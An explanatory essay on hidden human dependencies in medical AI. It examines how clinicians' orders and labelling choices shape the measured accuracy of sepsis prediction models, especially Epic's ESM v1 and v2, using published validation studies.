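# Hidden human dependencies in medical AI: what sepsis prediction and medical imaging show about isolating a task

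## How a medical task becomes a classification problem

Many medical AI programs learn from the records of past patients and then sort new patients. One program checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, another checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and another gives each patient in a hospital a running score for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Engineers call this classification. The program uses information about a case to put it into one of a few groups, most often "has the condition" and "does not".

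People who build or sell such programs tend to describe the job as self-contained, with the program taking in a scan and returning an answer. This assumes *task isolation*, the idea that one can define a task, test it and hand it to a machine apart from the people and work around it. *Human dependency*, meaning any human decision or action that a system's measured accuracy or real benefit relies on, puts that assumption in doubt. A hospital that buys a sepsis model gets the software but has to supply its own triage nurses, ordering habits and record-keeping in place of those at the hospital where the model was tested. When is it still safe to treat such a task as isolated?

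### From a clinical job to a score

A doctor on a ward has the open-ended job of noticing who is getting worse, working out why and doing something about it. A learning algorithm needs a much narrower task. In an example from *Machine Learning for Clinical Predictive Analytics* (2019), a developer wants to predict which intensive-care patients on round-the-clock dialysis will die. The inputs come from the hospital's database, which holds hundreds of variables on each patient, from vital signs and laboratory results to the text of clinical notes. The developer defines the outcome, asks experts which variables matter, and picks an algorithm to search for the function whose output best matches what happened to the patients in the training data. The recorded outcome for each patient, here death or survival, is the label.

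Death is an unusually clean label. For pneumonia or sepsis somebody has to judge whether the patient had it.

The model produces a probability or a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which staff will act. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that this choice should be made on medical grounds, not statistical ones. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine extensive operations on benign tumours for every one on a cancer. In discussions, clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds from 5% (19 such operations per cancer) to 40% (three for every two cancers). A woman with an estimated risk of 20% would get the more extensive operation at a 5% threshold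 and the less extensive one at a 40% threshold.

### Sepsis, and why no single test settles it

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection starts to damage its own organs. The current international definition, Sepsis-3, describes it as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection" (quoted in *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis*). A 2026 review, *Sepsis*, cites a model-based estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. Hospitals want early warning because mortality rises when treatment is delayed. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4% rise for each hour of delay.

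Fever, a fast pulse and failing kidneys can all have causes other than sepsis. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines (2026) call sepsis a clinical diagnosis and warn against ruling it in or out based on a single biomarker or test. A clinician has to decide whether the patient has an infection, whether an organ is newly failing, and whether the infection explains the failure.

Doctors disagree about all of this even when they have the full case history. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, gave 94 physicians, most of them intensive-care specialists, the same five written cases, including each patient's later hospital course. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity. For a patient with suspected pneumonia, heart failure and shock, 34% chose septic shock, the most severe category, and 30% chose "none of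 the above". The researchers had written the fifth case to be unmistakable, and nearly everyone classified it correctly; without it, agreement fell to 0.11. Only about one in six of the doctors they contacted finished the survey, and the categories predate Sepsis-3. But Rhee and colleagues point out that Sepsis-3 still leaves the same judgements about infection to the clinician.

### One patient, from the front door to the training data

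A hypothetical case shows where people are involved in turning a medical task into a classification problem. A 70-year-old woman who has had a cough for a week is now feverish and confused, and her daughter drives her to an emergency department.

That drive already helps determine which patients the hospital sees. Another family might have waited, or phoned a family doctor who prescribed tablets over the phone. Hospital software runs only on the people who reach the hospital, and the decisions that bring them there differ from place to place. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that local referral practices can narrow the range of patients in a radiology study. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, in which 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had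 a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres.

When a doctor in the emergency department suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray, blood cultures and a lactate test, the orders enter the record before any results do, and they reflect the doctor's suspicion. Clinicians often order laboratory tests because they already suspect something, and they test sicker patients more, according to *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those in a high-risk class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class. A model that takes such orders as inputs risks label leakage, the use of inputs that already reveal the answer. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning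 for Health* (2018) gives the example of a model that could "predict" death from the fact that staff had just switched off the ventilator.

A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the choice of machine affects the image. A classifier can use these effects as a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. The recorded answer to a yes-or-no question can also depend on who asks it. In one study, 40 clinicians examined 2,407 women with ovarian tumours and recorded whether each woman used hormonal therapy. Differences between clinicians accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the answers. Some clinicians recorded almost no users, while others recorded about 20%. A follow-up survey, described in Van Calster and colleagues' 2023 paper, found that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly and that the group disagreed on what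 counted as hormonal therapy.

If our patient's X-ray joins a training set, a radiologist next has to label it as showing pneumonia or not. When seven expert radiologists labelled the same 100 chest X-rays, all seven agreed on 52. Developers who want labels for thousands of patients often use diagnosis codes, but *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) points out that providers use these codes for billing, not research. Codes and similar administrative records also vary widely in quality. In the systematic review *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, the share of real cases that the records captured ranged from 44% to 91% across the middle half of the results.

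For sepsis, researchers commonly compute the label from the record by rule. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as septic if organ function worsened by a set amount around the time of a suspected infection. They inferred suspected infection from two clinician actions close together in time: a culture of blood or another body fluid, and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient for whom nobody ordered a culture is not a case under this rule, however ill she is. The measured sepsis rate also depends on the rule. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and got rates of 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2%.

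When the model's score for our patient crosses the threshold, an alert appears. For the alert to help, someone has to notice it, believe it, walk to the bed and do something they weren't already going to do. If the doctor has already started antibiotics, a correct alert may add nothing.

Suppose instead that the alert gets her antibiotics some hours earlier, her organs never fail, and she goes home. Her record shows a high score with no sepsis after it, which a later analyst would count as a false alarm. Nobody can observe what would have happened to her without the alert. If the hospital trains its next model on that record, it creates a feedback loop, because the first model's output changed her care and therefore the data.

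### What a test measures

To test a model, developers run it on stored cases and compare its output with the labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Both depend on the threshold, and lowering it catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

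The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the test that Van Calster and colleagues use as their illustration in the 2024 paper. They point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extreme risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

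In a test of this kind, the human steps are already done: families have brought patients in, doctors have ordered tests, and radiologists have labelled the images. Two models that run on the same file get the same referrals and labels, so any difference between their scores comes from the models. This makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the better model's score look like a property of that model alone. People in medicine have long viewed diagnostic tests this way, although sensitivity and specificity vary between populations. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons for this variation: most tests apply a cutoff to a continuous trait, and populations differ in how severe their disease is. Ledley and Lusted, early theorists of medical diagnosis, held that sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease and not on the population, which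 would mean that a hospital could expect a published study's figures to hold for its own patients.

### The same model with different patients

PPV shows the trouble most plainly, because it would change from hospital to hospital even if Ledley and Lusted had been right. Write *prevalence* for the share of patients who have the condition. Then

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

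In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same sepsis model, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%, on 10,000 patients each. At the first hospital, 6.4% of patients have sepsis, and at the second, 1.8% do. Wong and colleagues found both rates among the patients they analysed at two American health systems.

| | Hospital with 6.4% sepsis | Hospital with 1.8% sepsis |
|---|---|---|
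| Septic patients | 640 | 180 |
| True alerts (60% of them) | 384 | 108 |
| Septic patients without an alert | 256 | 72 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,360 | 9,820 |
| False alerts (12% of them) | about 1,123 | about 1,178 |
| PPV | about 25% | about 8% |

A nurse who answers every alert finds sepsis about one time in four at the first hospital and one time in twelve at the second. The model is the same at both, but families, ambulance crews and referring doctors send each hospital a different mix of patients.

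The example holds specificity at 88% to isolate one effect. In the real data, specificity varied between sites, and there is a general reason to expect this. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated a disease defined as having a continuous trait, such as blood sugar, above a cut-off. A test makes most of its mistakes on people near the cut-off, so its error rates depend on how many people in the population are near it. When the simulation lowered the average level of the trait, and prevalence with it, sensitivity fell and specificity rose.

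In one example, a hypothetical family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test had 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. About 10% of the doctor's own patients with such symptoms have a bacterial infection, so a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. A second study, in the general population, found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which would lower that chance to 50%. The first study left out the borderline cases that family doctors often see.

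### Testing somewhere else

The usual safeguard is *external validation*, which means testing a model on data from a different place or time than its training data. Internal validation uses patients from the same population, often a random portion of the records that the developers held back, so the same doctors and habits shape both the training and test data. For 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the data used to develop them and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the outside figure to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the patients, who were more alike in the outside data and therefore harder to rank.

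*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take "validated" to mean approved for clinical use. The 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues argues that no model is ever permanently validated, because patients and ways of measuring them differ between hospitals and change over time. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* makes a narrower claim, that nobody can validate a model without specifying where and how it will be used. This narrower claim seems more useful because it still allows people to trust a model within stated limits. Even the 2023 paper accepts that consistent results across tens of varied sites would be important and reassuring, though they wouldn't guarantee similar results at the next hospital.

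Such results would do much to justify isolating the task on grounds of accuracy, but showing that patients benefit requires other evidence. Van Calster and colleagues insist in the 2024 paper that good statistical performance cannot show that a hospital should use a model. Tests on stored cases also don't require anyone to respond to an alert.

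## The first Epic sepsis model and its use of doctors' suspicions

Many American hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. Epic says it serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Hospitals can switch on a sepsis model inside the software. Wong and colleagues date the first version, ESM v1, to 2018, though a health system in Colorado had licensed it the year before. By 2021 it had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Epic figures in Fierce Healthcare. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, did not have to review the model first, as Liz Richardson explains in the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Epic released a second version,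 ESM v2, in 2022, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

Researchers have tested ESM v1 at enough hospitals to work out roughly where its accuracy came from, and part of it came from the suspicions of the doctors the model was supposed to warn.

### What goes into the score

ESM v1 is a penalised logistic regression, one of the simpler kinds of prediction model. Each input *x* (an age, a pulse rate, a yes or no for some past diagnosis) has a weight *b*. The model adds up the weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability:

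p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

"Penalised" means that the fitting procedure adds a penalty for large weights, which shrinks those that do little to improve the fit. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Dutta and colleagues describe the first version's weights as static, whereas hospitals train the second version on their own records.

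The model produces a score from 0 to 100, which most hospitals in the published tests recalculated every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital sets its own alert threshold, and Epic suggested a value from 5 to 8.

The inputs cover demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory tests, medications and procedures. The medications include antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient has a score of 3 and an antibiotic order has a weight of 1. The order multiplies her estimated odds of sepsis by e, about 2.7, and raises her score to nearly 8. At a hospital with a threshold of 6, this triggers an alert, even though nothing in her body has changed since the previous score. The alert may go to the doctor who just placed the order.

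Doctors' judgements also shaped the label. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher then at the University of Michigan, told Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic had identified septic patients from billing codes and had set the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. If doctors missed a case and nobody billed for it, the training data would list the patient as not having sepsis. Singh said the model was "essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing", a remark that Tech Brew (2021) reprinted.

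*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) gave an early hint of the problem. It compared ESM v1 with an older warning score on 8,206 hospitalisations at five hospitals in Colorado. The researchers, one of whom worked for Epic, used diagnosis codes as the label, and ESM v1 did better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the patient's first lactate, a blood test that is part of a standard sepsis work-up. The researchers noted that some of those patients may already have come to the attention of the hospitals' existing sepsis programme. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay.

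### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They studied 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, with the model calculating a score every 15 minutes. They identified sepsis using clinical criteria, which required recorded evidence such as a failing organ, rather than billing codes alone. By these criteria, patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

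In the team's test, the scores predicted the onset of sepsis with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents.

At the hospital's alert threshold of six, the model raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its PPV was 12%, so staff who responded only to the first alert for each patient would have had to assess eight people to find one with sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, and whom an alert might therefore have helped. They made up 7% of all the sepsis cases.

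Epic disputed the study on several grounds. In its statement to Jercich, the company said that a threshold of six was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold with fewer false alarms. This is a fair point about the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed at six. The objection also doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

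The company also told reporters that the researchers had skipped the local validation and tuning that a hospital should do before turning the model on. But because the model's weights were fixed, a hospital could do little more than choose a threshold, rescale the probabilities and decide who should get the alerts. None of these steps changes how the model ranks patients, so they would have left the AUROC at 0.63.

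Epic had a better case on the definition of sepsis. It told Pew Charitable Trusts that the researchers had defined sepsis differently from the model, and a model that predicts one label well can easily do worse on another. Singh told Malcom that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it begins. But he argued that billing codes are imprecise, because hospitals and departments bill differently, and that a definition based on them is not the one that matters to patients. A model that predicts when doctors will notice something is also not useful to them.

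Epic's last argument was that the model, had it been running in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, though it amounts to about one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. The evidence conflicts on whether the alerts would have brought these patients faster treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) describes a study in which septic patients got antibiotics sooner when their doctors received the alerts, but another group of researchers saw no improvement.

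### Stopping the clock at the first order

The 2021 team tested whether the model could predict sepsis before onset, but by onset a doctor may already have been treating the patient for hours. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested whether ESM v1 could identify septic patients earlier, before *clinician recognition*, the moment when staff first act as if they suspect sepsis.

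Hospital records do not show when a doctor first suspects sepsis, so the researchers estimated this from the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. The data came from 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, when ESM v1 was scoring patients as part of routine operations. The researchers left out patients who arrived with sepsis or who received treatment before anyone had taken their vital signs.

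A patient counted as septic if she met either of two definitions from federal agencies. One requires two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other. Under that definition, the researchers set the onset at the time when the second of these conditions was met. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 hospitalisations, or 4.9%, by the combined standard.

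The researchers then gave each hospitalisation a single score, the highest the model had produced before a chosen cut-off time. This imitates how alerts work, since one score above the threshold triggers an alert. They repeated the calculation with three cut-offs and used the hospital's threshold of six for the sensitivity and PPV.

| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
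| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hypothetical patient has a score of 4 when her doctor orders a blood culture, 11 when her kidneys begin to fail and she meets the criteria, and 30 the next day in intensive care. Her score is counted as 30 under the first cut-off and 11 under the second, both high enough for the model to be counted as catching her. Under the third cut-off her score is counted as 4, which is a miss.

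As Kamran and colleagues point out, the 0.87 has no clinical meaning because it includes scores from patients who were already septic. The 0.62 is almost identical to the 2021 result from the same hospital. Before any of the orders, the model ranked patients no better than chance, and 95% of the patients above the threshold did not develop sepsis.

The last cut-off matters so much because staff usually acted before the patient met the criteria, placing at least one of the four orders by then in 84.8% of the septic hospitalisations. A doctor can order tests for a feverish, confused patient on suspicion alone, but the patient doesn't meet the criteria until evidence of organ dysfunction appears in the record. A national quality measure called SEP-1 also encourages American hospitals to treat patients promptly. The first order was for lactate in 47.1% of the septic hospitalisations, for antibiotics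 in 23.7% and for blood cultures in 20.0%.

The median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the medians for blood cultures and lactate were 46 and 43 minutes. But a quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before. A model can therefore raise its alert before the official onset of sepsis, which is called a positive *lead time*, and still alert after the doctor has acted.

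The researchers also ran the test separately for each type of order. Cutting off the scores at the first order for fluids hardly changed the AUROC (0.61), while cutting them off at the first blood culture lowered it to 0.53. The AUROC was 0.49 with the two diagnostic orders together (lactate and blood culture) and 0.55 with the two treatments (antibiotics and fluids).

Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from doctors' decisions to investigate, and not only from their decisions to treat. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect that sepsis is coming, so by the time the model produces a score after the order, that suspicion is already in the record. However, the diagnostic orders also tended to come earlier than the treatments, and sepsis is harder to predict further in advance.

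### Less data or fewer hints

This last difficulty applies to the whole experiment, because an earlier cut-off removes the doctors' hints along with everything else recorded in the meantime. At the time of the first order, septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The model may have done badly only because it had so little data.

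Kamran and colleagues tried two ways of telling these explanations apart. They first sorted the septic hospitalisations into five groups by the number of orders already on record at the first sign of treatment. In every group, the model did worse before the first sign of treatment than before the criteria were met. The gap was narrower among the patients with the fullest records, which suggests that a shortage of data explains some of it, but perhaps not all. However, this check doesn't fully separate the data from doctors' actions, because the researchers measured the amount of data by counting the orders doctors had placed.

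Their second check was more informative. They built a comparison model, also a penalised logistic regression, from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and information from past visits, but without doctors' current orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria, about the same as ESM v1's, and fell to 0.51 before any sign of treatment.

The comparison model did not use orders as inputs, so its drop of 0.09 gives a rough estimate of the effect of the earlier deadline alone. ESM v1 dropped by 0.15. By this estimate, the earlier deadline accounts for more than half of ESM v1's drop, and label leakage might explain the remaining 0.06. This assumes that the earlier deadline would hurt both models equally, which nobody has shown. The estimate could also understate the role of human judgement, since nursing scores may reflect some of a nurse's own concern about a patient.

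The scoring method may have added to the drop. Patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of five hours after admission, while those without it stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. A patient with days of scores has many more chances to reach a high maximum than one whose scores stop after a few hours. This would lower the AUROC of both models at the earlier cut-offs. It might also be why ESM v1 scored 0.47, slightly below 0.5, so that result doesn't prove the model was worse than guessing.

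The experiment gives strong evidence that ESM v1 gave Michigan's doctors very little information before they acted, and weaker evidence about why. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said the team suspected that some of the model's inputs encode "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", as the University of Michigan reported. This is likely, because the model's inputs include antibiotics.

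The study covers one hospital, and Singh was an author of both this paper and the 2021 one, but evidence from elsewhere points the same way. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. The alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of the sepsis cases, with a PPV of 7.6%. When Wong and colleagues tested both versions of Epic's model at four health systems, the first did not keep even moderate accuracy before clinicians recognized sepsis, but the second did. Early records can therefore hold useful information, despite the comparison model's 0.51.

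### The same weights at other hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations of ESM v1. Much of this spread comes from the choices already described, such as which label the researchers used and when they stopped counting scores. But results vary even when the method stays the same. Wong and colleagues used one definition of sepsis at all four health systems and measured AUROCs for ESM v1 from 0.65 to 0.84. At a sensitivity of 60%, the PPV ranged from 7% to 14%.

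In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), Lyons, Hofford and colleagues looked for the causes of this variation. They compared nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 patient encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. According to Malcom's summary, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A patient on chemotherapy, for instance, can have abnormal blood counts and a fast pulse without any infection. They concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

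This is a problem for hospitals deciding whether to buy the model, because those with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a warning. It also complicates the view that ESM v1 mainly follows doctors' suspicions. The three factors describe the patients rather than the staff, so a model without doctors' orders among its inputs might vary between hospitals in much the same way. However, nine hospitals are too few to separate the factors, because a large cancer centre tends to have all three. The comparison also does not rule out differences in how doctors order tests, which may themselves depend on how sick the patients are.

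### What a test order gives away

Antibiotics are an obvious sign that a doctor suspects infection, and a developer could delete them from the inputs. Laboratory tests are harder to deal with, because the result describes the patient's body but whether and when the test was done reflects somebody's decision. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how much information that decision provides.

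Researchers took the records of all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals had treated over one year in 2005 and 2006, apart from the very old and those with missing details. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they asked how well it predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. They first ignored the results and looked only at whether someone had ordered the test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, whether a test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups, such as cholesterol, patients who had the test were less likely to die.

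The researchers then compared each test's result with its *process variables*, which are facts about how care was delivered rather than about the patient's body. The process variables in this study were the hour of the day, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. When the researchers looked at pairs of consecutive tests, the result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 types of test. The timing was the better predictor for 118 of them, or 68%.

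The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. A high or low count can point to infection or leukaemia, yet patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. were less likely to be alive three years later than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. Survival was 85.4% for the 4 a.m. group, compared with 93.0% for 4 p.m. patients with a low count and 91.4% for those with a high one. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a blood test at that hour means that someone was worried or that the patient was already on a ward. Survival also varied with the time between tests. It was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous test, and more than 95% for those with an abnormal count after a gap of at least a year.

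Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time, and did not try to build a good predictor of survival. A model with hundreds of results would rely less on timing. Some of the effect of the hour may also be biological, because certain blood values rise and fall over the day. The advantage of timing also depended partly on knowing the gap between two tests. When the researchers used a single test and compared individual variables, the test result was the best predictor for 106 types of test and the hour was the best for 104.

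They treated the timing of tests as useful information rather than noise to remove. A test at 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's experience and intuition, which often appear nowhere else in the file, and a model that includes this information will usually predict better. But they warned that such a model might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data, since other hospitals have different routines. If a hospital moved its regular blood tests from the morning to the night, the same test times would mean something different.

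### Predicting from the bill

A larger study extended this idea from single tests to whole models. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built models without any measurements of the patient's body. They used billing data from 42.9 million hospital admissions of more than one day, at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Hospital bills list what staff did, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. For example, one heart attack patient's first day included an electrocardiogram, two blood cultures, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and an aspirin tablet.

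The researchers trained three sets of models, each with more information than the last. The first used demographic facts such as age, sex and type of insurance. The second added what was known on arrival, such as whether the admission was an emergency and the specialty of the admitting doctor. The third added every charge from the first calendar day. The researchers compared the third set with another team's published models, which used the full records of 216,221 patients at two hospitals, including test results and doctors' notes.

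| What the model predicted | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| A stay of at least a week | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The billing models came close to the published models despite several disadvantages. A patient who arrived at 11.30 p.m. had only half an hour of charges on the first day, while the published models had a full 24 hours of data for every patient. The published models also took more than 200,000 hours of processor time to develop, while each billing model took less than a day on a few processors. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar scores may be "looking over" the shoulders of clinicians, turning a doctor's existing worry into a number. They argued that developers should have to beat the billing models before offering advice about individual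 patients.

That is a sensible minimum, but the full-record models may deserve more credit. For deaths in hospital, the billing model's AUROC of 0.89 means that it wrongly ranked 11% of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, compared with 5% for the full-record model. Measurements and notes may have removed more than half of the errors, although the two sets of models used different patients and hospitals. The billing models also used each patient's age, which helps predict death but does not depend on a doctor's decision. Even if both sets of models had performed equally well, that would not have proved that the full-record models relied on orders, since doctors place orders in response to the same blood pressures and laboratory values that those models use.

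A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the billing models depended on doctors' thinking. The researchers trained a separate model only on heart attack patients, and it predicted the outcomes of later heart attack patients better than the model trained on all patients, even though the general model had far more data. The specialised model had an advantage because the same charge can mean different things in different patients, and a doctor's diagnosis had already settled which meaning applied.

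A model that relies on orders could also mislead a doctor directly. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who orders a test because she fears a serious condition, then rules it out when the result is normal. A model that associates the order with higher risk may still rate the patient as high risk. The doctor can't see that the rating is based on her own earlier suspicion, so she may start looking for another danger.

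The same model could work well for hospital administrators. The researchers suggest using such predictions to plan staffing and beds, which requires knowing how sick the current patients are as a group. Doctors' suspicions are good evidence of that, and an administrator has no other quick way to collect them. Whether an input counts as label leakage therefore depends on who will use the prediction and when. An antibiotic order is a legitimate input for a forecast of tomorrow's demand for intensive-care beds, but it undermines a warning meant for the doctor who placed the order.

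## The second Epic sepsis model and the definition of sepsis

Epic began work on a replacement for ESM v1 in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan paper appeared, according to a company statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (STAT) reports, based on internal documents, that Epic began advising hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics.

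That last change only partly answers the complaint that ESM v1's predictions reflected what doctors already suspected. Dutta and colleagues list ESM v2's inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, procedures, past hospital use and the medications staff have given, so the model can still learn from what staff do.

The mathematics is different too. ESM v1 added up weighted inputs, so a fast pulse pushed every patient's total up by the same amount. ESM v2 uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a fever and, if so, whether the white cell count is high, and gives each resulting group a number. The training procedure builds one small tree, finds where its predictions were wrong, builds a second tree to correct those errors, and carries on in this way. If h₁(x) is the number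 that the first tree gives to patient x, the total after M trees is

F(x) = F₀ + η × [h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)]

where F₀ is a starting value and η is a small constant that stops any one tree from counting too much. Because one question can depend on the answer to another, a fast pulse can count for a lot in a feverish patient and for little in someone who has just had an operation. The published score still runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't a percentage. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

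Dutta and colleagues studied Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern United States. Epic fixed the model's design and inputs, and staff matched each input to its equivalent in the local records. They trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic recommends training on at least 35,000. Hospitals that train the model on their own records each end up with a somewhat different model, so a published AUROC for ESM v2 describes the model trained at one hospital.

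### A test at four health systems

Most of the published evidence on Epic's tools concerns older versions. Patel and colleagues gathered 22 external validations of several Epic models that had appeared by August 2025. For sepsis, they combined three studies with 922,754 patients and got an AUROC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. One of the three, by Lyons and colleagues, supplied most of the patients and compared nine hospitals, where the AUROC varied widely, from 0.54 to 0.72. The other two studies both took place at Michigan, over overlapping periods.

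In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson replied that the meta-analysis largely covered first-generation models, and that researchers had since independently validated the current sepsis model at four health systems. The reply is right for sepsis, where all three studies tested ESM v1.

The four-system validation is the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, whose team included Andrew Wong and Singh from the critical 2021 paper. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Each system trained ESM v2 on its own records and switched its alerts to the new model. ESM v1 kept running without sending alerts, so both versions scored the same patients every 15 minutes. The researchers discarded any score from after a patient met the criteria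 for sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
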